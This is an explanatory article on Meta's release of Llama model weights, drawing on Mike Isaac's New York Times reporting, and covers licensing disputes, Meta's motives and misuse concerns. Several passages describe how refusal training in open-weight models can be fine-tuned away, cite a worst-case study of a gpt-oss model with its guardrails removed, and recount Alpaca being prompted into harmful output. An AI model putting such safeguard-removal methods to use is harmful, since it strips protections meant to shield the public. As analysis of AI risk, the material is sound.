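# Mike Isaac's New York Times Reporting on Meta's Llama Models and Its Turn to AI

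## Mike Isaac's coverage and what releasing a model's weights means

In February 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, began letting outsiders download its large language model, LLaMA (later written Llama). Large language models, which chatbots run on, learn patterns from huge amounts of text and can then produce text. OpenAI and Google, which then led the field, let people use their models only through the companies' own services. Meta's decision set off an argument over safety and competition that was still going in late 2026. By then Meta had spent billions on data centers and researchers but had still fallen behind its rivals. It had also restricted access to its best model and let outsiders download a smaller one. Mike Isaac of The New York Times has covered the story since 2023, often with his colleague Cade Metz.

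### The reporter and his articles

Isaac is the Times's Silicon Valley correspondent, based in San Francisco. Before joining the Times, he covered the decline of Hewlett-Packard and BlackBerry for WIRED and was a senior editor at AllThingsD and Re/Code, according to ProMarket's *Mike Isaac*. His reporting on Uber won the Gerald Loeb Award for business journalism, according to his publisher's profile, Penguin Random House's *Mike Isaac*, and became a book, *Super Pumped*. On his Times author page, *Mike Isaac*, he names Meta as his main subject and writes that he owns no stock in the companies he covers. He began covering Meta's language models in the spring of 2023.

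Isaac wrote most of this work with colleagues. Metz, who specializes in AI, co-wrote the first big article about LLaMA, which the NZ Herald reprinted. The two also wrote *Meta engineers see vindication in DeepSeek's apparent breakthrough* (The New York Times, 2025), which the investment site TipRanks summarized in *Meta gave away its AI technology which DeepSeek used, NY Times says*. Five months later, they wrote *In pursuit of Godlike technology, Mark Zuckerberg amps up the AI race*. Isaac also worked in larger teams, on *Ego, fear and money* (2023) with Metz, Weise and others, and on *Meta Lays Off 8,000 Employees, as A.I. Casualties Mount* (2026) with Tan and Huang. He alone wrote the 2024 article that the Oman Observer ran as *How AI made Mark Zuckerberg popular again*.

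| Published | Reporters | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Cade Metz, Mike Isaac | Meta gives LLaMA away; Google and OpenAI object |
| December 2023 | Cade Metz, Karen Weise, Nico Grant, Mike Isaac | How rivalries among technology executives started the AI race, with Meta in a minor part |
| May 2024 | Mike Isaac | Software developers warm to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, because of Llama |
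| January 2025 | Cade Metz, Mike Isaac | Meta's engineers feel vindicated when DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, builds on Llama |
| June 2025 | Mike Isaac, Cade Metz | New Llama models disappoint; Zuckerberg goes hiring, and executives discuss investing less in Llama |
| May 2026 | Eli Tan, Kalley Huang, Mike Isaac | Meta lays off 8,000 people and moves others to a new AI team |

A Times story about Meta's AI work may not be by Isaac. Eli Tan, whose name comes first on the May 2026 article, also covers the technology industry for the paper from San Francisco.

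Isaac has also discussed Meta on television, where he shares his opinions more freely. In PBS News Hour's *What Meta's open-source model means for the future of AI* (2026), he called the company "very behind in this A.I. race" and said anything Zuckerberg writes is at least a little self-serving, though he granted that Zuckerberg probably believes what he preaches about access to technology. In Isaac's articles, such judgments mostly come from people he quotes.

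### Where the facts come from

How much to trust a claim in these articles depends on how the reporters got it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave an on-the-record interview for the May 2023 article, and Zoubin Ghahramani, a Google vice president, made the case against Meta under his own name. For the same article, the Times saw screenshots of text from a Stanford system built on LLaMA and a private chat among the researchers there. This evidence is more reliable than someone's recollection, but it shows only what the system wrote and what one worried researcher thought about it. Elsewhere, Tan and colleagues quote an email in which Meta told managers how to present the new AI team to their staff.

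*Ego, fear and money* draws on interviews with more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs from across the industry, and little of it concerns Meta. The main item about the company predates Llama. Facebook, as it was then called, tried to buy the London laboratory DeepMind and offered its founders more than Google did, but Zuckerberg would not accept their conditions, which included a ban on military use.

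The Times's reporting on Meta's internal affairs relies mainly on unnamed sources. In June 2025 Isaac and Metz reported that executives in Meta's AI division had discussed "de-investing" in Llama, citing two people familiar with the discussions. Two people also told them about job offers to rival researchers, at least one as high as $100 million. One person told them that Meta was in talks to hire the executive Daniel Gross and the investor Nat Friedman. They attributed the claim that Zuckerberg knew Meta was falling behind to "people close to him," without saying how many.

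Citing two sources shows that the reporters did not depend on one person, but it does not show whether the two sat in the same meeting, heard the news from the same third person, or had just lost out in a reorganization. Isaac and Metz do supply other checks. They credit Bloomberg and The Information with reporting some of the details first, and they quote Meta's response that it remained "fully committed to developing Llama". The spokesperson did not deny that executives had discussed cutting back on Llama, which they could have done while the company was still fully committed to it.

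The sourcing in Isaac's May 2024 article is thinner in places. He describes a disagreement inside Meta over whether to release the models but doesn't indicate who told him about it, and the figure of more than 180 million downloads for Llama 2 comes from Meta.

The Times has a stake in the industry as well. In 2023 it sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that they infringed its copyright in news content; both companies deny it. Isaac's May 2024 article and the one he wrote with Metz in June 2025 both include a note about the suit. Most of the June 2025 article is about what went wrong at Meta, so it gives little support to a reader who suspects the Times of favoring Meta because Meta competes with both defendants.

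### What the weights are

A language model consists of a short program and a very long list of numbers called weights. The program turns a stretch of text into numbers, runs a fixed series of multiplications and additions on them, with the weights as the multipliers, and turns the result into a guess at the next word. The weights start out random, and with random weights the program produces gibberish.

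During training, a computer feeds the model a passage, compares the model's guess with the word that actually comes next, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. It repeats this across an enormous quantity of text, until the weights hold what the model has learned about grammar, facts and style. The smallest LLaMA had about 7 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 14 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop can store. Anyone who has that file and the program that runs it has the finished model.

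A company that publishes only its code gives away relatively little, because anyone who downloads it still has to train the model. Training typically takes hundreds of specialized chips and tens of millions of dollars, as Metz and Isaac explained in the article that the NZ Herald carried. Publishing the weights also gives away the result of that spending. Recipients can run the model at once, or alter it by fine-tuning, which is further, much cheaper training that adapts a finished model to a purpose they choose. That purpose may include removing the guardrails, the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests.

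A company that releases a model's weights gives up control it would keep if it released only the code. OpenAI can monitor how people use a closed model, refuse a customer or withdraw the model. Meta can't do any of this with a copy on someone else's machine. It tried to limit who first received the weights by vetting the researchers who applied, but within days someone had posted them on the message board 4chan.

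Figures from Meta and Stanford give an idea of how much computing the released weights save. In the February 2023 paper that introduced LLaMA, Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Meta reported that training the 7-billion-weight version took 82,432 GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour's work by one specialized chip, in this case Nvidia's A100. A few weeks later, a Stanford team fine-tuned that version into Alpaca, a model that follows instructions, and reported that this took three hours on eight A100s, or 24 GPU-hours.

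- Fine-tuning Alpaca: 8 chips × 3 hours = 24 GPU-hours
- Training LLaMA relative to fine-tuning it: 82,432 ÷ 24 ≈ 3,400

The original training would have taken 10,304 hours, or about fourteen months, on Stanford's eight chips. Because the team already had the weights, its own training took less than an afternoon.

The ratio makes fine-tuning look slightly cheaper than it was. Stanford's researchers trained Alpaca on 52,000 examples that they paid under $500 to have an OpenAI model write, so they also relied on a second company's expensive training. They put the chip time for fine-tuning at less than $100, or at most about $4 per GPU-hour. At that rate, the 7-billion-weight LLaMA would have cost no more than about $340,000 to train. But it was the smallest of four models, and that figure leaves out the experiments before the final run. Touvron and colleagues estimated that the whole project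 used 2,048 chips for around five months. If the chips ran constantly, that is about 7.5 million GPU-hours, or some $31 million at the same rate. The Times's figure of tens of millions is therefore about right for the whole project but much too high for the one model Stanford used.

### Why people dispute the term "open source"

Meta calls Llama open source, a term from ordinary software that means anyone may copy, modify and reuse the code. Whether Llama qualifies has been disputed since July 2023, when Meta released Llama 2 for commercial as well as research use.

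One complaint concerns the licence. As Robison reported in *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print* (2023), any company with more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release had to ask Meta for permission to use Llama 2, a clause that appeared to apply to Snapchat, TikTok and the Chinese app WeChat. Another clause barred everyone from using Llama 2 to improve other companies' language models. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of "open source", does not accept licences that discriminate against people, groups or uses, and it declared within days that Llama 2 did not qualify.

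Meta's side can reasonably reply that hardly anyone has 700 million users, and that the licence lets a hospital, a student or a start-up do nearly everything an open source licence would. Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, told Robison that Llama 2 was "not a fully open source system" but was far more open than other leading models of recent years. The 700-million clause has nothing to do with misuse, so it does not fit the defence some people make of licence restrictions, that they keep technology from bad actors. The Gartner analyst Rajesh Kandaswamy read the clause as a way to keep Meta's large competitors from benefiting.

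The other complaint is that Llama's weights are not like source code, and it would apply even if the licence were fully open. Programmers write source code in a form that people can read, and a computer turns it into the program that runs. Llama's weights seem more like the program that runs. Nobody can read through 7 billion numbers and see why the model answers as it does, and Meta has not released the text it trained the model on. The Stanford computer scientist James Landay says in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, "'Open weight' is not the same as 'open source.'" People still disagree about how much of the training a company must disclose. Llama also falls short of the standard the Open Source Initiative settled on in October 2024, which requires the weights, the training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially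 equivalent system.

The comparison with ordinary software is imperfect, though, because a programmer can do little with a finished program without its source code, whereas a developer can change a model quite deeply by fine-tuning the weights alone. For many practical purposes, the weights are what developers want. The term "open weights" plainly describes what Meta released and avoids the dispute.

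Publications still use "open source" and "open weights" inconsistently. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model that can run on a laptop, under Apache 2.0, as Patience noted in *Meta Reopens Its Models* (2026). Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence with no user threshold, so the first complaint does not apply to this model. The Times still classed it as open weights and "not fully open source" in a story that the Oman Observer reprinted as *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (2026). Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026), in Fortune, uses "open-weight" in the headline and "open source" in the first sentence.

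Isaac's articles have mostly used "open source" in Meta's looser sense. In May 2023 he and Metz defined it as code that people can freely copy, modify and reuse, and applied the term to LLaMA, although they also reported that Meta was vetting applicants. They separately explained what "releasing the weights" meant and why it mattered. In May 2024 Isaac called Llama 2 Meta's first "fully open-source" model and wrote that anyone could freely copy, modify and reuse it. Given the licence, "fully" and "anyone" are both wrong. By June 2025 Isaac and Metz had put the term in quotation marks and described it as technology "publicly shared for others to build on", which is vaguer and harder to fault. The technology writer M.G. Siegler has criticised Times headlines on his site, Spyglass, for treating open-weights models as open source.

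The wording matters because one of the main arguments for openness depends on it. On PBS News Hour, Isaac summed up the view of open-source advocates as "more eyeballs equals safer", meaning that if everyone can see how a program works, someone will find the flaws. That is plausible when the code is readable. With open weights, outsiders can test the model and examine its internals, but they have no source text in which to spot the mistake.

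## Why Meta gave its models away

In the weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, Meta's executives argued over whether to publish a language model of their own. A year later, Weise, Metz, Grant and Isaac reconstructed the argument in *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (The New York Times, 2023), part of the same series as *Ego, fear and money* by Metz and colleagues. Isaac's colleagues credited him as a co-author of the series in a newsletter that week, *The Race to Dominate A.I.* (The New York Times, 2023).

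### The debate of January 2023

Meta had released two chatbots before ChatGPT, and both had embarrassed the company. BlenderBot, released in August 2022, generated claims that Donald Trump was still president and that Zuckerberg was "creepy". Galactica, released two weeks before ChatGPT, was meant for scientists, but it would write a paper on the history of bears in space on request. It also cited research that did not exist, as Goldman reported in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (2024). Meta shut it down after three days. Zuckerberg had spent most of 2022 on the metaverse, his plan for virtual worlds entered through headsets.

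About six weeks after ChatGPT appeared, LeCun flew in from New York for a routine management meeting. In the lunch line, he told Zuckerberg that Meta should match OpenAI's technology and build an assistant that could do things on the internet for its user. He warned that websites like Facebook and Instagram could otherwise become extinct. At dinner, Zuckerberg told him, "I think you're right." LeCun had long argued that if Meta published its work, outside researchers and developers would improve it far faster than Meta could alone. The New York Times cites one unnamed person for each conversation. They may be the same person, and the story makes LeCun look good.

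LeCun's researchers in Paris had nearly finished a model called Genesis and wanted to release it as open source. Meta's legal and policy staff resisted, according to five people familiar with the discussion. They pointed to the previous seven years, in which the company had faced an uproar over hate speech and misinformation and, after the 2016 election, scrutiny from Congress. They warned that Meta would be blamed if people with bad intentions got hold of the model. Two people said that Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, told Zuckerberg that an open approach could attract regulators who were already targeting the company.

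In late January, Zuckerberg called executives to his office and announced that he would reorganize parts of the company, move hundreds of people and hold weekly meetings on AI. He wanted to put something out quickly, and Genesis was ready. Meta renamed it LLaMA and released it to about 4,000 outside researchers. Meta then received more than 100,000 requests for access.

This was less than the Paris team had asked for, since Meta vetted applicants and offered no licence for commercial use. LeCun explained on X that Meta was cautious because of Galactica. The last time it had made a language model available to everyone, he wrote, "people threw vitriol at our face". Zuckerberg's January decision therefore settled how fast Meta would move, but not how open it would be. The leak to 4chan within days undid the compromise. Newstead's warning also proved right when Senators Josh Hawley and Richard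 Blumenthal wrote to Zuckerberg in June demanding answers about the release.

The leak also gave advocates of openness a new argument. Goldman reports that demand for the leaked model surprised Meta's leaders. A law firm could train its own specialized version and own the result, a health care company could control how it handled patient data, and researchers could examine the model's inner workings. LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's research lab, wanted a wide release for the next model, Llama 2. Other executives asked how Meta could ever charge for something customers had learned to expect for free, and what the legal consequences would be if someone used it to go on a hacking spree. After weekly calls on the subject, Zuckerberg made the decision himself. LeCun remembers him saying, "Okay, we're just going to do it." Llama 2 came out on July 18, 2023, for both research and commercial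 use, with licence restrictions that critics still complain about.

Goldman quotes the participants by name, which makes this account easier to check than the one from January. But the story of the final decision comes from LeCun, who won the argument, and Ahmad Al-Dahle, whom Zuckerberg had put in charge of generative AI.

### What Meta said it would gain

LeCun said in the May 2023 interview that the NZ Herald carried that "progress is faster when it is open," and he compared AI to the consumer internet, which grew on open standards that anyone could build on. Zuckerberg made the same case on Facebook when he released Llama 2, writing that a more open ecosystem would unlock more progress. A Google engineer warned colleagues in a leaked memo that Google and OpenAI could lose their lead to open-source software like LLaMA. But outsiders publish many of their improvements, so Meta's rivals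 can use them too, and faster progress for the field does not necessarily improve Meta's position in it.

In that interview, LeCun also asked whether people wanted "a couple of powerful American companies" to control every AI system. He thought the public and governments would reject the technology if companies like Google and Meta, his own employer, controlled it.

He also made a more ordinary business argument, that "the platform that will win will be the open one". If developers everywhere build on Llama, they learn its quirks, write tools for it and become reluctant to switch, which makes Meta hard to dislodge. Metz and Isaac compared this with Android, the phone operating system that Google gave away to compete with Apple. Phone makers got a free system without having to write one, and Google got its moneymaking search engine and app store onto most of the world's phones.

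The comparison with Android only partly fits. Android phones usually come with Google's services, so Google profits when people use them, whereas a company that runs Llama on its own machines sends Meta neither money nor data. Zuckerberg has also complained for years that Apple and Google restrict Meta's apps through their app stores. Google gave Android away and still gained power over Meta, so a free platform does not by itself prevent a few companies from controlling a technology. But Meta has less control over Llama than Google has over Android, because it cannot take back a copy of the weights once someone has it.

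Meta could afford to give its models away because it does not sell access to them. Most of its revenue, which was $135 billion a year when Goldman wrote, came from advertising. In his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg wrote that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" the way it would for companies that sell closed models. OpenAI, for example, would be giving away its product if it released the weights of its best model.

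Meta gave up relatively little by releasing its models, but observers disagreed about what it gained. Abhishek Nagaraj, a business professor at Berkeley, told Goldman that this was "the big puzzle" and that the policy was hard to justify on purely economic grounds. Shweta Khajuria, an analyst at Wolfe Research, called it "a stroke of genius" that would attract talent and speed up Meta's own products. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, thought Zuckerberg was mainly trying to stop someone else from getting a monopoly. If a good model is free, nobody can charge much for a slightly better one, and Meta never has to depend on a supplier that might also be a competitor. Wendell's explanation holds even if Llama earns nothing, and it fits what Zuckerberg has written about Apple and Google.

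### Does outside scrutiny make open models safer?

Zuckerberg's remaining argument is about safety. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an August 2026 essay on Meta's website, he wrote that widely used open source systems have proven more secure because more people can find their weaknesses, fix them and upgrade to the repaired version. Ordinary software often does work this way, but nobody can read a model's weights as they would read source code, so it is unclear how much of this process applies to models.

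The argument that releasing a model's weights helps people find its faults holds up fairly well. Users of a closed model mostly have to ask questions and read the replies. Someone with the weights can test the model as often as they like without asking the company, and can repeat a test a year later on the same version. They can record the numbers inside the model as it works out an answer, change some of them and see how the output changes. They can also calculate which small changes to a prompt are most likely to overcome a refusal.

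Models are harder to repair than open source software. A programmer who finds a bug in open source software can point to the faulty lines and send in a correction, but someone who discovers that a model gives dangerous medical advice has no line to correct. They can fine-tune their own copy, but the fault may come back with a prompt they did not think of, and the model may get worse at something else. They may never learn where the fault came from, because Meta does not publish the training data. The same is true of Muse Glimmer, the model Meta released alongside the essay. As The Nightly notes in *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg's 6500-word vision*, users can download and alter it but do not get all the ingredients that went into it. Even if Meta publishes a corrected version of a model, it cannot make anyone install it.

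Zuckerberg writes that companies handling security incidents, such as Hugging Face, have relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities. This recent example is evidence that defenders find open models useful, but not that anyone made those models safer by inspecting them.

All this supports a narrower claim than Zuckerberg's: open weights let more people find and study a model's flaws. That is valuable, particularly for researchers to whom no AI company would otherwise give access. But it doesn't show that a released model does less harm than a closed one. When William Brangham of PBS News Hour asked Isaac whether there was evidence either way, Isaac described the trade-offs and said he could see both sides, but he cited no evidence.

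### Zuckerberg's new popularity and the 2024 essay

Llama did a lot for Zuckerberg's reputation. In May 2024 Isaac reported that software developers were warming to him because of it. Six months later Goldman similarly found that developers saw him as a champion of "democratizing tech". Two years earlier, people had mocked him for the metaverse and blamed his company for political polarization and harm to teenagers.

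By November 2024 Goldman put total downloads of Llama models at over 600 million. That figure overstates the number of users, because one developer can download a model many times and many people who download one never use it. Lambert, by then at the Allen Institute for AI, gave a more useful figure when he said that more than 90 percent of the open models in use derived from Llama. He said developers accepted that Zuckerberg "has some corporate realities that will distort his messaging", but they needed the models.

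The July 2024 essay came out when Meta's position was at its strongest. On several benchmarks, the largest Llama 3 model matched or beat the best closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Zuckerberg told investors that month that people would look back on Llama 3.1 as the point when open-source AI started to become the industry standard, as Linux had. No single company owns Linux, a free operating system, but Meta trained Llama, wrote its licence and decided when the next version would appear.

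The essay combined a public argument with a commercial one. Zuckerberg called open source "necessary for a positive AI future", as Fortune (2025) quotes it, because more people would have access to the technology and a small number of companies would not hold all the power. He was equally open about Meta's own interest, which was to make sure that it always had the best technology and was not "locking into a competitor's closed ecosystem". Both arguments give Meta a reason to want free models to exist, but they conflict when the best model is Meta's own and publishing it would help a competitor. A year later Zuckerberg was writing more guardedly about what Meta would release.

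### The 2026 essay and Muse Glimmer

Meta returned to open releases on August 10, 2026, with Muse Glimmer. The model has 30 billion weights and can run on a single consumer graphics chip, according to 钟 (2026), in *扎克伯格发布6500字AI宣言*, a report for the Chinese technology site IT168. It is about four times the size of the smallest LLaMA. At two bytes per weight, it would take up 60 gigabytes, more than consumer graphics chips normally hold, so people who run it on one presumably use a compressed version. Meta also promised to release the weights of a more powerful model, Muse Spark 1.2, within weeks. Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, noted that Meta had struggled to keep up with rivals that had not taken the open approach.

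Zuckerberg's essay, published the same day, covers much more than open weights. His main claim is that no superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people want incompatible things. He argues that safety has to come from a balance of power, with many people and companies directing AI systems that check one another. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he says, that person would win in court even when they were wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He makes a similar argument about hacking. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to secure their systems.

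The lawyer example assumes that everyone's lawyer is equally good. Elsewhere in Meta's essay, Zuckerberg says that people will be able to buy more computing power at auction, so a rich litigant could have a lawyer that thinks for much longer. He relies on this inequality in his argument about security, where he writes that defenders will keep ahead of criminals because they will have more computing power and can get more intelligence out of the same models. If that is right, giving everybody the same model does not give them equal power, and a good deal depends on who owns the data centers.

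He is more cautious about biological and chemical weapons. He admits that there are few precedents to show how likely an attack is, and says Meta should change its strategy if harmful examples begin to appear. In the meantime, he wants governments to control dangerous materials and approve new treatments faster. For computer security, he proposes that AI companies give the government early versions of their models during training, along with engineers to help fix critical systems, so that the public doesn't have to wait for a long review. He also opposes restrictions on foreign open models and defends distillation, in which developers train one model on another's output.

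Much of what Zuckerberg means by distributing superintelligence does not involve releasing weights. He wants billions of people to have a personal agent, with free versions and a private mode in which even Meta cannot see their information. Meta could provide these agents while keeping the model on its own servers. His answer to AI systems that improve themselves also depends on large companies. Meta, other leading labs and cloud providers would build enough computing capacity to keep up with such systems while reserving most of it for people's own goals. This would spread the use of AI much more widely than control over it. A related criticism is that Zuckerberg preaches individual empowerment while controlling which AI assistants people can reach through his apps. Earlier in 2026 the European Commission had told Meta to restore rival assistants' access to WhatsApp.

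Near the end, Zuckerberg makes a modest commitment to open models. Now that Meta's new AI division is running, he writes, "we will resume releasing some open source models soon." The word "some" leaves Meta free to keep its best models, although he argues a few pages earlier that the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He also announces that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. This is a real check if the directors are willing to use it, but they would have to oppose Zuckerberg, the controlling shareholder, whose votes keep them on the board.

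Some critics rejected Meta's direction entirely. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, told Fortune (2026) that Meta had chosen a path of "human replacement and disempowerment". He was not reassured by the idea of everyone having a superintelligence if nobody could control one. He wanted governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development and favored AI tools that people can control.

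On PBS News Hour that evening, Brangham asked Isaac how much of this was philosophy and how much was competition. Isaac thought Zuckerberg was both sincere and self-serving. He connected Zuckerberg's belief in open technology with what he preaches about social media, that everyone should be able to share on Facebook and Instagram and that a few outlets should not control the media. But Isaac thought Zuckerberg was also acting out of self-interest, because Meta needed to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. By "flooding the zone" with free software, Meta could get more people to try its models and perhaps unseat the leaders.

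This fits what Isaac and his colleagues had reported about January 2023, when openness already looked like a way for Meta to catch up. It fits the years in between less well. In July 2024 Meta had roughly caught up with its rivals, at least on several benchmarks, and it still let outsiders download its largest model. It began to hold back its best work only after it had fallen behind again.

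## The objections: misuse and help to rivals

Critics of Meta's openness worried that people would misuse its models and that competitors and foreign armies would benefit from work Meta had paid for. The argument about misuse began only a few days after LLaMA came out.

### The leak and the Stanford demonstration

Once someone had posted LLaMA's weights on 4chan, Meta could no longer control who got them by vetting applicants. Copies spread through BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so there was no central copy to delete.

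In the May 2023 article that the NZ Herald reprinted, Metz and Isaac reported that Stanford had made Alpaca from LLaMA for a few hundred dollars and put it on a public website. Moussa Doumbouya, a Stanford researcher, got it to explain how to dispose of a dead body without being caught and to write racist text, some of it supporting Hitler's views. In a private chat, he compared distributing the technology to "a grenade available to everyone in a grocery store". Stanford soon took the demonstration down. Tatsunori Hashimoto, the professor who led the project, said the team had become more and more worried about misuse outside research.

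The text was ugly, but it probably gave a murderer little that a crime novel would not. Stanford's removal of the demonstration is stronger evidence for the critics. Stanford could shut it down because the model ran on the university's own computers, but nobody could shut down the copies of LLaMA on other people's machines, and anyone with a copy could fine-tune it much as Stanford had.

Google's Ghahramani told the Times that his company wanted "to think more carefully" before giving away details or code, because they could be misused. His concern could be valid even though Google also had a commercial reason for caution, since one of its engineers had just warned that free models threatened its lead.

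LeCun replied that small numbers of people could already produce disinformation and hate speech, and that social networks such as Facebook could tightly restrict it. Nobody can prevent people from creating such material, he said, "but you can stop it from being disseminated".

This is a reasonable answer about propaganda, which does nothing until many people see it. But it depends on the networks catching the material, and a model that writes endless variations gives them more to catch. The answer works less well for fraud, because a con artist needs only one reader. If the message goes through WhatsApp, Meta's own encryption prevents the company from reading or blocking it. The answer fails for hacking and biological weapons, because a person can use a model's help to attack a computer or work on a pathogen in a laboratory without posting anything on a social network.

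### The senators' letter

Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology. They wrote to Zuckerberg on June 6, 2023, that Meta must have known LLaMA would spread and seemed to have done no meaningful risk assessment beforehand (U.S. Senate, 2023). They also doubted the word "leak", because LeCun had said publicly that open models were key to Meta's commercial success.

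In their example, ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone's son who needs money to get out of a difficult situation, while LLaMA wrote it. They added that LLaMA would also produce answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism. The example isn't very alarming, since most people could write that note themselves in a minute, though a fraudster might want ten thousand of them, each for a different family. But their letter contained little evidence that anyone had yet done serious harm with LLaMA. They mentioned people using the model to automate conversations on Tinder, but their examples of graver abuses involved Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that people had used to make pornographic fakes of real women, and ChatGPT, a closed model.

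In their letter, the senators accepted that outside researchers could find weaknesses more easily in an open model than in a closed one, and that open models could keep a few corporations from dominating the field. Their main objection was that a company can change a closed model after release if people abuse it, whereas LLaMA, they wrote, "will always be available to bad actors".

The senators asked Zuckerberg how many researchers Meta had approved, whether it had considered letting them use the model on Meta's servers instead, and whether it had any policy on when a model was too capable to release. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an "open science-based approach", the policy the senators were asking about. Six weeks later Meta released Llama 2, this time without vetting users.

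### Llama 2 and its guardrails

Meta took more care with Llama 2, training a chat version to refuse harmful requests and publishing rules on acceptable use. But it also released the base version, which lacked that training, so people who wanted a model without guardrails could download one.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, defended the release in an interview for Axios' *Meta's double-headed Llama*. Government experts feared that people would adapt free models to help make biological weapons. Clegg said that when testers asked Llama 2 for sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, the problems were "very marginal" and easy to mitigate. He said Llama 2 was not among the most capable models and was "much, much dumber" than the artificial general intelligence people worried about. He also accepted that safety sometimes required a closed model.

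Clegg's argument was plausible for Llama 2, the model he was defending, but it gets weaker as the models improve. A year later, Meta was presenting its largest Llama 3 model as a match for the best closed ones, so it could not also claim that the model was too limited to be dangerous.

Training a chat version to refuse doesn't solve the problem either, because the refusal behavior is stored in the weights. A company teaches a model to refuse by rewarding refusals during training, and anyone who has the weights can resume the training and reward the opposite. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this to gpt-oss, OpenAI's own open-weights model, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The model's refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it did about as well as before on tests of general ability. DeepSeek's researchers concede in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025)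 that further fine-tuning could compromise a public model's protections.

A company that offers a closed model checks requests with filters that run on its servers, separately from the model. Anyone who downloads an open model's weights can run it without such filters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this problem as fundamental to managing open models.

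### How much do open weights add to the danger?

Removing a model's guardrails only matters if the model can help with something dangerous. In OpenAI's study, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the company's model as dangerous as they could before its release. They imagined an attacker with expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train it further. They removed the refusals, gave the model extra training in biology with access to the web, and trained another version on hacking contests. Then they compared these versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three Chinese open-weights models.

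The altered gpt-oss did worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The altered model was generally slightly better at biology than the other open models, but it did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI went on to release gpt-oss. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that on most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

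OpenAI was judging its own product, and most of the biology tests were harmless stand-ins for the tasks an attacker would face. The researchers also did not give the Chinese models the same extra training, and they acknowledge that this underestimates what those models could do at worst. The existing danger was therefore greater than the scores showed, and gpt-oss probably added even less to it than the comparison suggests.

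OpenAI roughly halved several of its biology datasets for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology as a comparable model without that reduction. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to make open models safer by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that attackers have less to extract. Stricter filtering may work better.

The study tested gpt-oss, so its results don't directly apply to Llama. But Wallace and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 paper as an example of judging a model by how often the released version refuses, which tells you little about what an attacker could turn it into. This criticism is a bit harsh, because Meta also had volunteers attempt hacking and weapons-planning exercises with and without Llama 3, and reported no significant benefit from the model.

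All of this evidence is also getting old. By the time of the study, OpenAI already treated a newer closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons. The Singapore Consensus puts the best open models only several months behind the best closed ones. If so, people have probably been able to download models of similar ability for some time, without enforceable safeguards.

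Bengio and colleagues also explain how risk could build up even if studies of each release were reassuring. Developers often assess how much a release adds to the risk from models that are already out. Each release may add little, but it then becomes part of the baseline for the next one. If ten releases in a row each raised some risk by 5 percent, each might look acceptable, but the risk would end up about 63 percent higher (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), and nobody could withdraw the earlier releases.

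Zuckerberg's argument that defenders will have more computing power gives Meta a better reply on hacking than LeCun had in 2023. It could well be true of large companies that fix flaws quickly, though less so of a hospital running ten-year-old software. The argument is weaker in biology, where Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage and that AI may increase it. In Meta's August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is less money in it than in hacking. That is a fair point about motive, but during those decades an attacker also needed expertise, which critics fear a model could supply. Zuckerberg also promises to change strategy if harmful examples appear, but that can only apply to future models.

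It was still unclear as of August 2026 how much risk open models add compared with closed ones, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). One reason is that much of the evidence of hackers using AI comes from companies monitoring their own services. No company can monitor what people do with Llama on their own machines, so a lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that the models are harmless.

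### Llama in the Chinese and American militaries

On November 1, 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some with ties to the People's Liberation Army, had used a Llama model to build a chatbot for military use. According to Nover's summary of the report in *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers*, they called it ChatBIT and said in a June paper that it could eventually help with intelligence analysis, strategic planning, training and command decisions. Meta's rules banned military uses and spying. The company told Reuters that the researchers had broken those rules and that it had taken unspecified action against them. It also called the use of "a single, and outdated, version" of Llama irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI.

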